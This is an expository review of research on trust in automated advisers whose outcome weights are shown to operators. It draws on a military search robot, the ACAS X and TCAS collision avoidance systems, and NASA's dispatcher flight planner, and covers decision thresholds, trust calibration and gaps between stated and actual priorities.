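# Trust in automated systems that show how they weigh outcomes, and how that trust is repaired

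## What does it mean for a machine to weigh outcomes?

Research on trust in automation studies when people rely on machines and whether they are right to do so. Some of this research concerns machines that weigh one bad outcome against another. A collision warning in a cockpit weighs the risk of a crash against needless alarms, and a military advisory robot may weigh injury against delay. A machine's outcome weights are the numbers or ranking that set how much one outcome counts against another. Designers can hide these weights in the software or show them to the operator, the person who supervises the machine or decides whether to follow its advice. Seeing the weights might help an operator judge when to follow the machine. It also gives the operator a standard to judge the machine against if its behaviour turns out to follow other priorities.

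*Value Alignment and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat, Lyons and colleagues, 2024) reports experiments on how far people trust a robot's advice. In the experimental task, a soldier searches a town for gunmen, building by building. A drone scans each building and reports the probability that a gunman is inside. A robot then recommends either going straight in or waiting for an armoured robot, which protects the soldier but takes time to arrive. The arithmetic behind the robot's advice is simple enough to do by hand.

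Each choice has a cost:

cost = w × (health lost) + (1 − w) × (time lost)

Here w, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight on health. In the simulated version of the task, meeting a gunman without protection costs 10 points of health and waiting costs 10 points of time. Write p for the probability of a gunman. Waiting costs 10(1 − w) for certain, because the armoured robot takes just as long to reach an empty building. Going straight in costs 10w if there is a gunman and nothing if there isn't, which averages out at 10wp. So waiting is the cheaper choice when

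10(1 − w) < 10wp, that is, when p > (1 − w)/w.

The right-hand side is the decision threshold, the probability of harm at which the machine switches from one action to the other. With w = 0.8, the threshold is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25, so the robot advises waiting when the drone reports more than a 25% chance of a gunman. With w = 0.6, the threshold is 0.4/0.6, or about 0.67. With w = 0.5, it is 1, so the robot never advises waiting, because no probability exceeds 1.

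In that last case, the robot never recommends protection even though it weights health and time equally, because the delay is certain and the injury is only possible. Bhat and colleagues note the same thing about the equal-weight robot in their simulation.

The threshold also depends on the size of the losses. If a person loses H points from injury and C points from delay, it becomes (1 − w)C/(wH). When people did the task, an unprotected encounter reduced health by 5 points and the armoured robot took about 15 seconds to deploy. If each second counts as one point, w = 0.8 gives a threshold of (0.2 × 15)/(0.8 × 5) = 0.75, three times the earlier threshold for the same w. The number 0.8 is therefore of little use to an operator who doesn't know what one unit of health and one unit of time stand for.

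### Alarms make the same trade

An alarm also has a threshold, which implies a weight even if nobody wrote one down. Roulston and Smith show this with Aesop's shepherd boy in *The Boy Who Cried Wolf Revisited*. If running to help costs the villagers C and losing sheep costs them L, the boy should shout whenever the probability of a wolf exceeds C/L. Six villagers who each give up an hour's work at $10 lose $60, and three sheep at $200 each are worth $600. The boy should therefore shout whenever the chance of a wolf is above 10%, and up to nine in ten of his shouts could be false without his having done anything wrong.

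This is equivalent to the soldier's rule, because substituting C = 10(1 − w) and L = 10w turns C/L into (1 − w)/w. A threshold of 0.1 means that a missed wolf counts as ten times as bad as a wasted run up the hill. Lowering the threshold means accepting more false alarms in return for fewer missed wolves, and raising it does the opposite.

The trade-off between misses and false alarms is worse when hazards are rare. Suppose an alarm catches 99% of real hazards and sounds in only 1% of harmless cases. If one case in a thousand is a real hazard, operators will hear about ten false alarms for each true one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences*, a paper on imperfect automation, points out that keeping misses low when hazards are rare increases false alarms, and that a high rate of false alarms can lead operators to ignore the advice altogether.

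Roulston and Smith calculate the best warning threshold if people heed warnings more often when the threshold is higher. In their simplest version, every forecast probability is equally common and the share of people who comply equals the threshold, so three in ten respond to warnings issued at 30%. The best threshold is then about 58%, even when responding costs almost nothing compared with the loss, whereas the standard rule would put it near zero. The UK's severe weather service was using 60% for its early warnings, and they offer imperfect compliance as a possible justification. That justification is weak for extreme weather, because when they make high-probability forecasts rare and the public very intolerant of false alarms, raising the threshold cuts expected costs by less than 5%.

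The exercise shows that a threshold need not reflect anyone's view of how bad the outcomes are. It may also allow for how people react to warnings.

### Where the weights come from

Sometimes designers write the weights directly. The best documented case is the Airborne Collision Avoidance System X (ACAS X), designed to succeed the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) that aviation authorities require on large airliners. Both systems advise pilots to climb, descend or level off when another aircraft comes too close. *Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (Kochenderfer, Holland and Chryssanthacopoulos, 2012) explains that the designers of ACAS X assign a large penalty to a near mid-air collision and small penalties to alerting the pilot, with further penalties for reversing an advisory or demanding a faster climb or descent. Long before take-off, a computer uses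 these penalties to work backwards from the moment of a possible collision. For every arrangement of the two aircraft, it adds the penalty for each advisory to the average penalty of the situations that might follow, weighted by their probability, and stores the totals in a table. During flight, the system looks up the option with the lowest total once a second and gives the pilot any resulting instruction, such as to climb.

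Choosing those costs took a good deal of trial and error. *Optimizing the Next Generation Collision Avoidance System* (Holland, Kochenderfer and Olson, 2013) describes nine rounds of tuning over fifteen months. The first three versions alerted pilots less often than TCAS but ordered more climbs and descents, which disrupt traffic. The team raised the general cost of an alert and added a cost that grew with the gap between the advised vertical speed and the current one. By the last round, simulations showed 28% fewer disruptive alerts than TCAS and a collision risk 59% lower. Because the team adjusted the costs until the system's behaviour met its targets, the final values are not a considered judgement of how bad a needless climb is compared with a crash.

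Software can also learn weights from data. In *Evaluating the Impact of Personalized Value Alignment in Human-Robot Interaction* (Bhat and Shi, 2023), a robot estimated each person's health weight from their choices in the building-search task. The software starts with a spread of possible values and, after every choice, shifts its estimate towards the values that make that choice likely. With the 10-point losses above, a soldier who walks straight into a building with a reported 40% chance of a threat is acting more like someone with w = 0.6 (threshold 0.67) than someone with w = 0.8 (threshold 0.25), so the estimate drops.

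A strict priority order uses no exchange rates. If the soldier's safety comes strictly first, the robot advises waiting even if the chance of a gunman is one in a million, and it considers delay only when choosing between equally safe options. No weight below 1 gives this result, since even with w = 0.99 the robot advises going in when the risk is below about 1%.

TCAS comes fairly close to such an order. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) gives a simplified account of its logic, in which the system first picks the direction, up or down, that yields the greater vertical separation. It then picks the mildest advisory in that direction that still secures a required distance (400 feet in the example given), so the pilot's convenience counts only once separation is adequate. ACAS X gets a similar effect by adding costs. When two equipped aircraft meet, one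 transmits a message such as "Do Not Climb", and the system on the other adds a large cost to every manoeuvre that would conflict with that message. The system is still summing costs, but this one is large enough to work as a prohibition.

### Why an accurate machine can still give unwelcome advice

In the soldier's case, if the drone reports a 40% chance of a gunman, the robot, with w = 0.8, advises waiting. The soldier is in more of a hurry, would set the weight at 0.6, and wants to go in. Both accept the 40%, so they disagree only about the weight. A more precise drone would settle this only if it moved the probability below 0.25 or above 0.67, where both weights lead to the same choice.

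Experience may not settle the matter either. Six in ten buildings with a 40% reading are empty, and each time the soldier waits outside an empty one, the advice looks like a waste of time. In simulations by Bhat and colleagues, trust stayed low even when an extremely cautious robot advised an equally cautious human, because the simulated human judged the advice by what was found in the building, not by the odds beforehand.

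Similarly, Holland and colleagues report that pilots are generally reluctant to climb towards an aircraft above them or descend towards one below. Crossing the other aircraft's altitude is occasionally the safest way out of a conflict. Pilots could be reluctant because they weigh the outcomes differently, but they could just as easily doubt the prediction, and we can't tell which from a rejected piece of advice alone. The ACAS X team tried to keep crossings rare, and the tuned system issued fewer than half as many crossing advisories as TCAS.

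### Trust, reliance and the grounds for them

The soldier who walks in against the robot's advice has chosen not to rely on it, but he may still trust it. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), a review of the field, distinguishes trust from reliance. It defines trust as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Reliance is behaviour, such as following advice, leaving the autopilot on or skipping a check. Trust guides reliance but does not determine it, since an operator may trust a machine and still lack the time to engage it.

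Other instructions can also affect whether people rely on a system. In 2002, two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany. One crew had followed an air traffic controller's instruction to descend although TCAS, the onboard collision avoidance system, was advising a climb, while the other crew was obeying TCAS. The first crew did not rely on the system at the critical moment, but it is much harder to tell from their actions how much they trusted it.

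Lee and See call trust calibrated when it matches what the automation can do. Overtrust is trust that exceeds the automation's capability. For example, the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* failed to step in when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before running aground. Distrust is trust that falls short of the automation's capability, as when paper-mill operators rejected automated controllers that could have helped them.

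Calibrated trust in a machine that weighs outcomes has to match what the machine will do as well as what it can do. A robot with w = 0.6 would send the soldier into a building at a 60% risk even if its information were flawless. Calibrated trust can also be selective. A soldier may reasonably trust the drone's scan but not the recommendation that follows from it.

In *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust*, Mayer, Davis and Schoorman (1995) identify three grounds on which people in organisations trust others. Ability is competence within some domain. Benevolence is the belief that the trusted person wants to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity is the belief that the trusted person keeps to principles the truster finds acceptable, and it depends partly on whether that person's actions match their words. The three can vary independently, so a highly able manager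 may still have doubtful integrity.

The trust model of Mayer and colleagues describes parties that act with volition, and a robot has no good will. Lee and See adapt the model to machines by pairing ability with performance (what the automation does), integrity with process (how it works) and benevolence with purpose (why its designers built it). On this reading, operators who wonder whether a machine is on their side are mostly wondering about the people who made it.

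A robot's outcome weights are largely separate from its ability. Two robots with weights of 0.8 and 0.6 can be equally competent. If the robot's weight openly differs from the soldier's, the soldier may doubt its benevolence, because its purpose doesn't match his own, or its integrity, because he finds its principle unacceptable. The definitions allow either reading, so researchers could reasonably classify the same disagreement differently. If the robot's actual weight differs from the one it announced, the problem is more clearly one of integrity, because its actions don't match its words.

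### Stated and actual weights

Stated weights are the weights or priorities that the machine, its display or its maker presents to operators as the ones the machine uses. Actual weights are those that best explain what the machine does. A priority mismatch is a difference between the two large enough to change some decisions.

Suppose the display gives the weight on health as 0.8, which implies a threshold of 0.25, but the robot's advice follows a weight of 0.6, which implies a threshold of about 0.67. When the drone reports less than 25% or more than 67%, the advice matches what the display would lead the soldier to expect. Between those figures, the robot advises the soldier to go in when its stated weight requires waiting. How often this happens depends on the drone's reports. In the simulation by Bhat and colleagues, the reports clustered around 10% for empty buildings and 90% for occupied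 ones, so a robot could advise on many buildings before its advice revealed the mismatch. A smaller gap might never change the advice. For example, moving w from 0.80 to 0.81 lowers the threshold from 0.25 to about 0.23, which changes no decisions if the drone reports in steps of ten percentage points.

A system's published weights can fail to explain its advice even when no one has lied. Katz and colleagues describe how ACAS X applies extra costs while it is running, for instance to hold back descend advisories at low altitude. Publishing only the costs behind the original table would describe the weights honestly but incompletely. The search robot also considered how its present advice would affect the soldier's trust at later buildings, so its recommendation could depart from the simple threshold even though its weights on health and time had not changed. One of the robots that Bhat and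 Shi tested learned the human's weights but kept advising according to its own. A display that presented the learned weights as the robot's priorities would have misled the operator.

A mismatch is also different from an ordinary error. If the drone reports 10% and there turns out to be a gunman inside, sending the soldier in was still consistent with the robot's stated weight of w = 0.8. The estimate was poor or the soldier was unlucky. If the drone reports 50% and the robot sends the soldier in, the advice contradicts the stated weight, whether or not anyone is inside. A soldier who meets the gunman without having seen the drone's reading cannot tell these two cases apart.

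## How can a machine show its weights, and do people understand them?

A soldier can catch the search robot departing from its stated weights only if he can work out what those weights require. For example, the robot with a health weight of 0.8 and losses of 10 points each for injury and delay advises waiting when the chance of a gunman exceeds 25%. How easily he can work this out depends on how the designer presents the weights, which could be as numbers, a slider, a decision threshold, a ranked list of priorities, a reason in words, or examples of the robot's decisions.

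### What an operator can work out from each form

Numbers carry the most information. A soldier who sees 0.8 for health and 0.2 for time, and who knows the size of the losses, can calculate the 25% threshold himself and recalculate it if the armoured robot slows down. But the robot may not simply add the two costs, as a pair of weights suggests. For example, it might count delay double once the soldier is wounded, because he then needs to get out quickly. The threshold for a wounded soldier would then be 50%, but he couldn't tell that from the two numbers. This is an interaction, meaning that the weight of one factor depends on the state of another.

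A slider shows the same number and lets the operator change it and see how the advice changes. Its scale is easy to misread because the robot never advises waiting at 0.5, even though the midpoint looks neutral. Equal movements also change the threshold by different amounts. Moving from 0.5 to 0.6 lowers it by 33 percentage points, while moving from 0.8 to 0.9 lowers it by 14. A simpler control is a switch between a few modes with different safety margins. *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels* (Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues, 2022) suggests this for space missions that tolerate different amounts of risk.

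If the display gives the threshold itself, the soldier can compare the drone's reading with 25% and know what the robot should advise, without doing any arithmetic. But the threshold depends on the size of the losses, so it drops to 12.5% if a faster armoured robot halves the delay. A soldier who remembers 25% and hears "wait" at a reading of 20% might wrongly conclude that the robot had abandoned its stated priorities.

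People can easily remember a ranked list such as "safety first, speed second", but they can predict little from it. The list fits every health weight above 0.5. At 0.51 the robot sends the soldier in unless the chance of a gunman exceeds 96%, and at 0.99 it holds him back at anything above about 1%. The list also fits a strict order in which speed only breaks ties. With three or more priorities, it also doesn't show whether the second and third together can outweigh the first. Designers could therefore change the weights a great deal without contradicting the list.

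A reason given in words explains one decision. If the robot advises waiting "because a 40% risk of injury outweighs the delay", the soldier learns which factors counted and that the weight on health is above about 0.71, since any lower weight would have sent him in. If the robot then sends him in at a 20% risk, he learns that the weight is below about 0.83. Further examples narrow the range, and the most useful are close to the threshold between waiting and going in. Examples can also reveal an interaction between factors, but only if they include a case where it affects the decision, such as a wounded soldier.

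The choice of examples therefore matters a lot. *Explaining Reward Functions to Humans for Better Human-Robot Collaboration* (Sanneman and Shah, 2021) surveys ways to explain a reward function, the rule software uses to score outcomes, such as the search robot's weighted sum of health and time. One way is to show what the machine does in the situations where a wrong choice would be worst. For the search robot, those are buildings that almost certainly contain a gunman. At a reading of 95%, the average loss is 7.6 for going in and 2 for waiting. But any robot with a health weight above about 0.51 would wait there too, so the soldier would learn that the robot avoids obvious danger and almost nothing about how likely a gunman must be before it waits.

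Examples that suit a computer may not suit a person. Lee (2024), in a thesis on teaching people a robot's reward function through demonstrations, points out that the standard algorithms for inferring weights from behaviour do not account for how hard each demonstration is for a human to learn from. Even specialists can find it hard to tell whether a reward function expresses what someone wants. Muslimani, Johnstonbaugh and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL*, propose a check that compares the function's ranking of several complete runs of a task with a domain expert's ranking.

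A display can also combine the weights with the current situation. For a building with a 40% reading, it could show an expected health loss of 3.2 for going in and a time loss of 2 for waiting. *Enhancing autonomy transparency* (Luo, Du and Yang, 2020) tested a similar display in a treasure hunt where an assistant recommends the next square. Gold earns 500 points, a pit loses 100 and a monster loses 1,000. The display lists the available squares with the probability of each outcome and the expected score. A square with equal chances of a pit, gold or nothing scores about 133, and replacing the pit with the monster lowers the score to about −167. Players can see how heavily the monster counts without calculating. They played for the same points as the assistant, so they had no unfamiliar weights to discover. The experiment measured their trust and reliance, not their understanding.

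### Tests of understanding

Someone can know a machine's weights and still fail to predict what it will do. Sanneman and Shah note that this can happen even when people are shown the whole reward function, and they propose four tests to measure the two abilities separately. In the first two, people describe in their own words how the robot decides, or pick the factors it uses from a list and weight them. In the other two, they choose the best of several courses of action by the robot's standards, or do the task as they think the robot would.

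*Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (2025), a review, reports that a statistical analysis by Sanneman and Shah found a split between "feature alignment" (agreement on the factors and their weights) and "policy alignment" (agreement on the resulting behaviour). The review identified only two studies in which people explored a system's components or interacted with it to assess alignment.

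*An Empirical Study of Reward Explanations With Human-Robot Interaction Applications* (Sanneman and Shah, 2022) compared explanations experimentally and found that showing people the weights directly, as a reward function, was effective at every level of complexity. People still understood less and reported a higher workload as the number of factors grew. The next best method was abstraction, which merges several factors into one. A flight planner might, for example, combine fuel, delay and crew hours into "operating cost". Full or nearly full information raised workload, whereas abstractions lowered it in the most complex tasks. But an operator who sees only "operating cost" can't tell how the planner trades fuel against delay.

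*An Information Bottleneck Characterization of the Understanding-Workload Tradeoff in Human-Centered Explainable AI* (Sanneman, Tucker and Shah, 2024) used maps to test how much a designer can leave out before people misunderstand. In one experiment, each square of a five-by-five grid had a value between −1 and +1. Participants did not see the values, only a coloured map that grouped the squares into one to eight regions. They ranked squares by value and drew the best route from a start to a goal.

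The researchers measured each map's complexity and distortion. Complexity is the number of bits the map retains about the squares. A map with a single region has a complexity of zero, and one with four equally common regions has a complexity of 2 bits. Distortion is the average squared error of the best guess at a square's value, given only its region. If a region contains two squares worth 0.2 and 0.6, the best guess for both is 0.4, which is off by 0.2 each time, so the distortion is 0.04. Some maps grouped squares by value and others by position, for instance in vertical strips, which gave the researchers maps with equal complexity but different distortion.

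Fifty-one people took part, and the analysis excluded six who failed attention checks or gave incomplete answers. People tended to understand less when distortion was higher. In the grid with random values, the rank correlation between distortion and understanding was −0.83 for the ranking test and −0.68 for the route test. In the smooth grid, where values decreased gradually from one best square, the correlations were −0.97 and −0.63. Workload rose with complexity in the random grid (a correlation of 0.53), but the weaker rise in the smooth grid (0.23) could easily have been due to chance.

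Choosing a good route was easier than ranking the squares. In a line fitted to the results from both grids, the route score is about 1, its maximum, when distortion is zero, but the ranking score is only 0.35. The ranking score is harsh, because someone who gets half of the comparisons between squares right earns only a third of the marks, and participants had no way to rank squares of the same colour. But they evidently didn't need the exact order to find a good route. Similarly, a soldier could predict most of the robot's advice from a rough idea of its weights, as long as few readings fall near the threshold.

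A second experiment, with 47 participants (45 analysed), used values attached to colours. Distortion again correlated with worse rankings, though more weakly (−0.47 and −0.40), but this time it had no significant relationship with how well people chose a route. Sanneman and colleagues note that the colour maps were harder to visualise and warn designers to take care with such displays. The experiments were also online surveys with no time limit, which took people about 20 to 28 minutes on average. A pilot or dispatcher in an emergency would have less time to study a display and would probably learn less from it.

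People may not understand a machine's decision if they see only part of its calculation. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning to Mere Mortals* (2019) gave 124 participants different views of software playing a simple strategy game. Some saw bars that divided the software's predicted score into types of reward, some saw maps that highlighted what it was attending to, and others saw both or neither. Only seeing both made a statistically significant difference to people's understanding. The bars alone show the predicted gain from an action but not which objects on the screen led to that prediction.

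### When the robot is still learning its weights

All these displays describe fixed weights. *In situ bidirectional human-robot value alignment* (Yuan, Gao and colleagues, 2022) studies a harder case, in which the machine's weights change as it learns from its operator. In the study's game, a commander sends three robot scouts to find a safe path across a map of 400 tiles. The scouts can pursue four goals: saving time, investigating suspicious devices, exploring tiles and collecting resources. The commander receives a percentage for each goal. One goal may dominate, for example, or two may count equally. The scouts must infer these percentages.

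In each round, every scout proposes a move and explains it, and the commander accepts or rejects each proposal. The scouts' software treats accepted proposals as more likely to fit the true percentages than rejected ones. It also assumes that the commander is trying to teach, so it considers why a helpful teacher would choose this combination of answers over the other seven possible for three proposals. The explanations show the commander the scouts' current estimate of the percentages, which the commander can correct through later answers. The software keeps the explanations short by leaving out repetition and focusing on what has changed.

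The researchers randomly assigned people to three types of explanation. They report that the scouts could infer the commander's weights during play and make their estimates understandable to the commander. They also found that some explanations improved how people worked with the scouts without convincing them that the scouts had understood their priorities. A useful explanation may therefore do little to convince operators that the machine shares their aims.

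The study's design makes it hard to tell how well people would understand the weights of an unfamiliar machine. The scouts' weights moved towards the commander's, so a commander who assumed that they matched his own would have estimated them more accurately as the game went on. The same assumption would mislead him about a machine whose priorities stay fixed and differ from his.

Watching a machine's behaviour can also mislead people about which priority needs attention. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu (2026) asked 12 people to correct a robot arm carrying a mug by guiding it through the movement. The arm was supposed to keep the mug upright, stay close to the table, and avoid a laptop and any people, but it had learned from demonstrations that neglected one of these four aims. Participants knew all four. Before correcting the arm, they got no guidance, watched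 its own attempt, or received a sentence naming the aim it was uncertain about. They often misidentified the neglected aim after watching the attempt, but the great majority reported emphasising the right one after receiving the sentence.

The arm also learned better from the demonstrations that followed the sentence. Much of this benefit came from the learning software, which could assume that people had concentrated on the named factor and so gave it extra weight. When the researchers applied the same weighting in all three conditions, the differences were no longer statistically significant. Five people liked the sentence best, five the attempt and two no guidance. Some who preferred the attempt found it easier to fix a concrete movement than to respond to an abstract description. The sentence was always correct and named a factor without giving its weight, so the study supports naming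 the factor at issue but doesn't show whether people can judge how much it counts.

### Two aircraft systems with written priorities

ACAS X, the collision avoidance system, weighs outcomes using numerical penalties that its designers tuned for collisions, alerts and reversals. Engineers wrote the logic of its predecessor, TCAS, by hand over many years, and the justification for some of its rules has been lost. Slides from the FAA, the US aviation regulator, compare how engineers modify the two systems' alerts. With TCAS, they change thresholds, rules or assumptions about how the aircraft will behave. With ACAS X, they can change the penalties behind the stored table, the extra penalties that apply in flight, or the model of how aircraft move. Changing that model can change the advice even if every penalty stays the same, so a complete list of the penalties would not let a pilot predict what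 the system will advise.

The slides also give an example of the totals that the system compares: 0.8 for no alert, 0.1 for levelling off, 0.9 for descending and 0.2 for climbing. The system advises levelling off, which has the lowest total. A pilot who saw these four figures would learn that climbing was a close second and descending the worst choice, but couldn't work out the penalty for a collision, because a large penalty with a small probability can give the same total as a smaller penalty with a larger probability. The pilot also couldn't easily inspect the whole stored table, which uses five variables to summarise each situation in the design that the Flight Safety Foundation describes.

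The change from rules to penalties is much less visible in the cockpit. *Collision Risk and Operational Impact of Speed Change Advisories as Aircraft Collision* (2022) explains that the designers of ACAS Xa, a member of the ACAS X family, made its vertical alerts equivalent to those of the existing TCAS II to minimise retraining and confusion. Pilots who switch systems can follow familiar instructions without knowing that they come from a different calculation. This makes sense because pilots must respond quickly, and reading a display of penalties would be a poor use of the few seconds they have. But pilots can therefore fly with ACAS X without ever seeing its weights as numbers, so publishing the weights would help engineers and regulators more than pilots.

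The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which takes control of a fighter and pulls it away from the ground, has three priorities that a pilot could easily memorise: do no harm, do not impede the pilot, and avoid a collision. Not impeding the pilot matters because fighter pilots sometimes fly low on purpose. If the system keeps taking control when it doesn't need to, the pilot has a good reason to switch it off, and then it can't prevent any crashes.

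Research on pilots supports this reasoning. Hobbs and colleagues report that avoiding nuisance activations was a prominent factor in pilots' trust in automation. One pilot thought a single mistake would probably lead pilots to turn a system off and lose its protection. Other research they cite found that frequent false alarms lead pilots to deactivate critical alarm systems. Pilots also viewed automation very positively when its behaviour was familiar and consistent with their training and with how they would fly manually. These findings are about how automation behaves, and don't show whether reading a list of its priorities changes a pilot's trust.

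The list also doesn't settle the most important decision, which is when the system should act. Taken literally, "do not impede" would rule out every automatic recovery, since each one takes control from the pilot. The designers must therefore distinguish a pilot who is about to hit the ground from one who is flying low and will pull up in time. Like an alarm's threshold, the moment at which the system acts sets the balance between false alarms and misses. A pilot who knows all three priorities still has to learn how close to the ground he can fly before the system takes over.

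## Do operators rely more on a machine that shows its weights?

*A Human-Autonomy Teaming Approach for a Flight-Following Task* (Brandt, Lachter and colleagues, 2017) is the closest test of whether people rely more on a machine when they can see how it weighs outcomes. It tested NASA's Autonomous Constrained Flight Planner, software that helps airline dispatchers on the ground find another airport when a flight can't land where it planned to. The software scores nearby airports on factors such as risk, fuel, distance, arrival time and medical care, weights the scores, and ranks the airports by their totals. The version tested showed operators the weights and let them change them. Only four dispatchers and two pilots took part.

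### A planner with adjustable weights

Each participant sat at a simulated ground station and followed up to 30 aircraft. During a 50-minute session, about six flights needed a new destination because of bad weather, a mechanical fault or a sick passenger. The participant chose the type of emergency from a menu, which loaded preset weights, and the planner returned a ranked list of airports. Everyone did one session with only the ranked list and another that added sliders showing the weight on each factor and a table giving each airport's figures in ordinary units, such as nautical miles. Participants could move a slider and run the search again.

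Brandt and colleagues give the example of a medical emergency, for which the preset weights favour medical care and arrival time. The planner put Cheyenne first because it had a trauma centre three nautical miles from the airport. Denver was closer to the aircraft, but its trauma centre was further from the runway.

An example with invented scores out of 10 shows how the weights determine the choice between the two. For simplicity, only these two factors count in the example, and their weights add up to 1.

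| | Medical care | Arrival time | Total with 0.7 on medical care | Total with 0.3 on medical care |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cheyenne | 9 | 5 | 7.8 | 6.2 |
| Denver | 5 | 8 | 5.9 | 7.1 |

If m is the weight on medical care, Cheyenne scores higher than Denver when 9m + 5(1 − m) > 5m + 8(1 − m), or when m is above 3/7 (about 0.43). A dispatcher who thinks 0.7 is too high can lower it to 0.5 and see that Cheyenne still leads, 7.0 to 6.5, so her disagreement with the planner doesn't change which city ranks first. If she lowers it to 0.3, Denver leads.

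The table of ordinary units can make the weights unnecessary. Suppose Denver is 5 minutes closer by air but the ambulance ride there takes 15 minutes longer. A dispatcher can add up the minutes and see that the passenger would reach a surgeon 10 minutes sooner via Cheyenne, without deciding how much medical care counts against arrival time. Participants got the table and the sliders together, so the experiment can't separate their effects.

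Participants rated the weights 8.33 out of 9 for usefulness in diversion decisions. NASA HAT Lab's *Contingency Management with Human Autonomy Teaming* (2018), a set of slides on the project, includes one participant's comment that the sliders showed how their decision differed from the computer's. With the extra features, participants were also more confident that the airports they chose were appropriate (7.83, compared with 6.33 without them).

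Their stated reliance changed little. Asked whether they would rely on the planner's recommendation without hesitation, they averaged 5.67 with the features and 5.17 without. The p-value was .41, so a difference this large would often occur by chance even if the features had no effect. But a sample of six people is too small to rule out an effect. The p-value implies a 95% confidence interval from a fall of about 0.9 points to a rise of about 1.9.

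For the same reason, the results don't show that the display raised people's trust in themselves but not in the planner. Their confidence in the planner's recommendations rose from 5.33 to 6.67, almost as much as their confidence in their own choices. The rise was not statistically significant (p = .17) because the answers varied more from person to person.

In *Measuring the Effectiveness of Human Autonomy Teaming*, Strybel, Keeler and colleagues found that the same six people took an average of 101 seconds to change a flight plan with the extra features and 64 seconds without them. With the features, participants looked at the planner for longer (54 seconds against 28). They spent some of that time moving the sliders, but still looked at the planner for 42 seconds when nobody touched them. They spent less time on the other displays, such as flight instruments and airport charts (10 seconds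 against 16, p = .06). Strybel and colleagues suggest that time on those displays may reflect how much operators verify the planner's advice. If so, people who could see the weights examined the planner more closely but checked it less against other sources.

An extra 37 seconds is harmless when the problem is fog at the destination, but it could matter a lot in a fire. Strybel and colleagues ask whether the slower decisions were better but do not answer the question.

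The sliders also make it harder to say what counts as reliance. In the scenario with a fire in an aircraft's lavatory, five of the six participants changed the weight on distance. Two changed weights when there was bad weather at the destination, and only one did in the medical emergency. A dispatcher who changes a weight accepts the planner's data and arithmetic but not its weighting. If she moves the slider until the airport she already wanted ranks first, a simple count of accepted recommendations would record her as having followed the machine.

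Other features of the sessions could explain any of these differences. The sessions with weights also included an electronic checklist, which participants liked slightly more than the weights (8.67 against 8.33), while the comparison sessions used paper. Brandt and colleagues write that a window with the planner's reasons appeared in both kinds of session, but slides by Strybel and colleagues on the same experiment show that window without any reasons in the comparison session. If the slides are right, participants saw the planner's reasons only in the sessions with weights.

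At the end, everyone wanted a tool like this for real flights, but participants were still reluctant to let it make the decision. One said it "needs some TLC to be trusted". *Human-Autonomy Teaming in a Flight Following Task* (Shively, 2017) says the project's data suggest both potential advantages and disadvantages.

### Probabilities and reasons instead of weights

A year earlier, Sadler, Battiste and colleagues had tested the same planner on 12 airline pilots without showing them any weights (*Effects of Transparency on Pilot Trust and Agreement*). In each of six scenarios, a pilot had to find airports for six aircraft under time pressure. In some scenarios the planner gave only its recommendation and basic facts about the runway. In others it added the probability, for example 55%, that the aircraft would land on the first attempt rather than have to go around and try again. In the rest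 it gave both this probability and a few sentences of reasons, such as a comment on the crosswind.

According to the planner's estimates, the best available airport had a success probability of at least 80% for half of the aircraft and between 40% and 65% for the other half.

Trust, measured with a seven-item questionnaire, rose with the amount of explanation and was highest when pilots saw reasons. Pilots looked up the airport's weather report or approach chart 62% to 65% of the time when they saw only the recommendation, and 28% to 44% of the time when they also saw the probability, with or without reasons. Adding reasons to the probability made no real difference to checking, so the pilots evidently took the number as a substitute for looking. This is a little surprising, because "55%" contains no weather information, unlike a sentence about the crosswind, which can replace a look at the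 weather report.

Operators also used the planner's estimated chance of success to decide when to investigate other airports. They investigated others in 74% of cases when the planner showed no probability, about three-quarters when it showed a low chance of success, and about 38% when it showed a high one. This is a sensible way to divide limited time for someone with six aircraft to land.

The evidence that pilots followed the planner more often when it was more transparent is much weaker. Sadler and colleagues write in their abstract that agreement with the planner's recommendations increased with transparency, but in their results section they report no statistically significant effect (p > .10). Pilots already landed where the planner recommended between 73% and 95% of the time, which left little room for an increase.

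An average could also hide two opposite effects. For the safer landings, five pilots accepted every recommendation with no explanation, eight with the probability and seven with reasons as well. For the riskier landings, the numbers were five, six and two. So explanations may have encouraged pilots to accept advice that looked safe and to reject advice that looked dangerous. Sadler and colleagues suspect something similar but say their statistical method was poorly suited to detecting it. If they are right, transparency can raise or lower reliance, depending on what the operator sees.

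The pilots who turned down risky recommendations were choosing something worse by the planner's estimates. Sadler and colleagues note that pilots seemed to believe the risk estimate without believing that the planner had found the best airport. Different priorities might explain part of this. In interviews, pilots said that in an emergency they care about distance and about whether their airline has services at the airport. The planner's estimate in this experiment covered the risk of the flight and landing but not airline services. A pilot could therefore accept the 55% but reject the recommendation because he wanted an airport where his company had mechanics. The display did not show him that the estimate left this out. Two experts who tried the scenarios beforehand had asked for a way to make some factors count more than others, which the 2017 version provided.

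### Is less checking a gain?

Checking the planner's advice can waste time. If the planner is usually right and a pilot has five other aircraft waiting, each approach chart he reads for a landing that is already safe delays a more urgent decision. Pilots' own judgement can also be worse than the planner's. *An Experimental Study of the Effect of Transparency on Pilot Trust* (Ho, Koltai and Johnson, 2014) describes earlier research in which many pilots preferred long runways even when a shorter one had better weather and wind. Those who made poor choices for the sake of a longer runway tended to crash in the simulator, and trusting the planner more would have helped them.

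But Sadler and colleagues' experiment couldn't measure the harm from less checking, because the planner always recommended the airport that was best by its own estimates. As an invented example, suppose the planner is badly wrong in 20 out of 1,000 diversions and a check reveals nine out of ten of these errors. Pilots who check 63% of the time will miss about 9 of the 20. Pilots who check 36% of the time, the middle of the range for those who saw a probability, will miss about 14. If a check takes a minute, the pilots who check less will save four and a half hours but make about five more bad diversions. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how they use the time and how bad the diversions are.

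This calculation assumes that pilots skip checks at random. They would do better if the display led them to check when the planner is most likely to be wrong. A low probability of landing doesn't quite do this, because it measures how difficult the landing is, not how reliable the estimate is. If the planner's data don't include a runway closure, it may show a 95% chance of success, which makes the pilot less likely to check.

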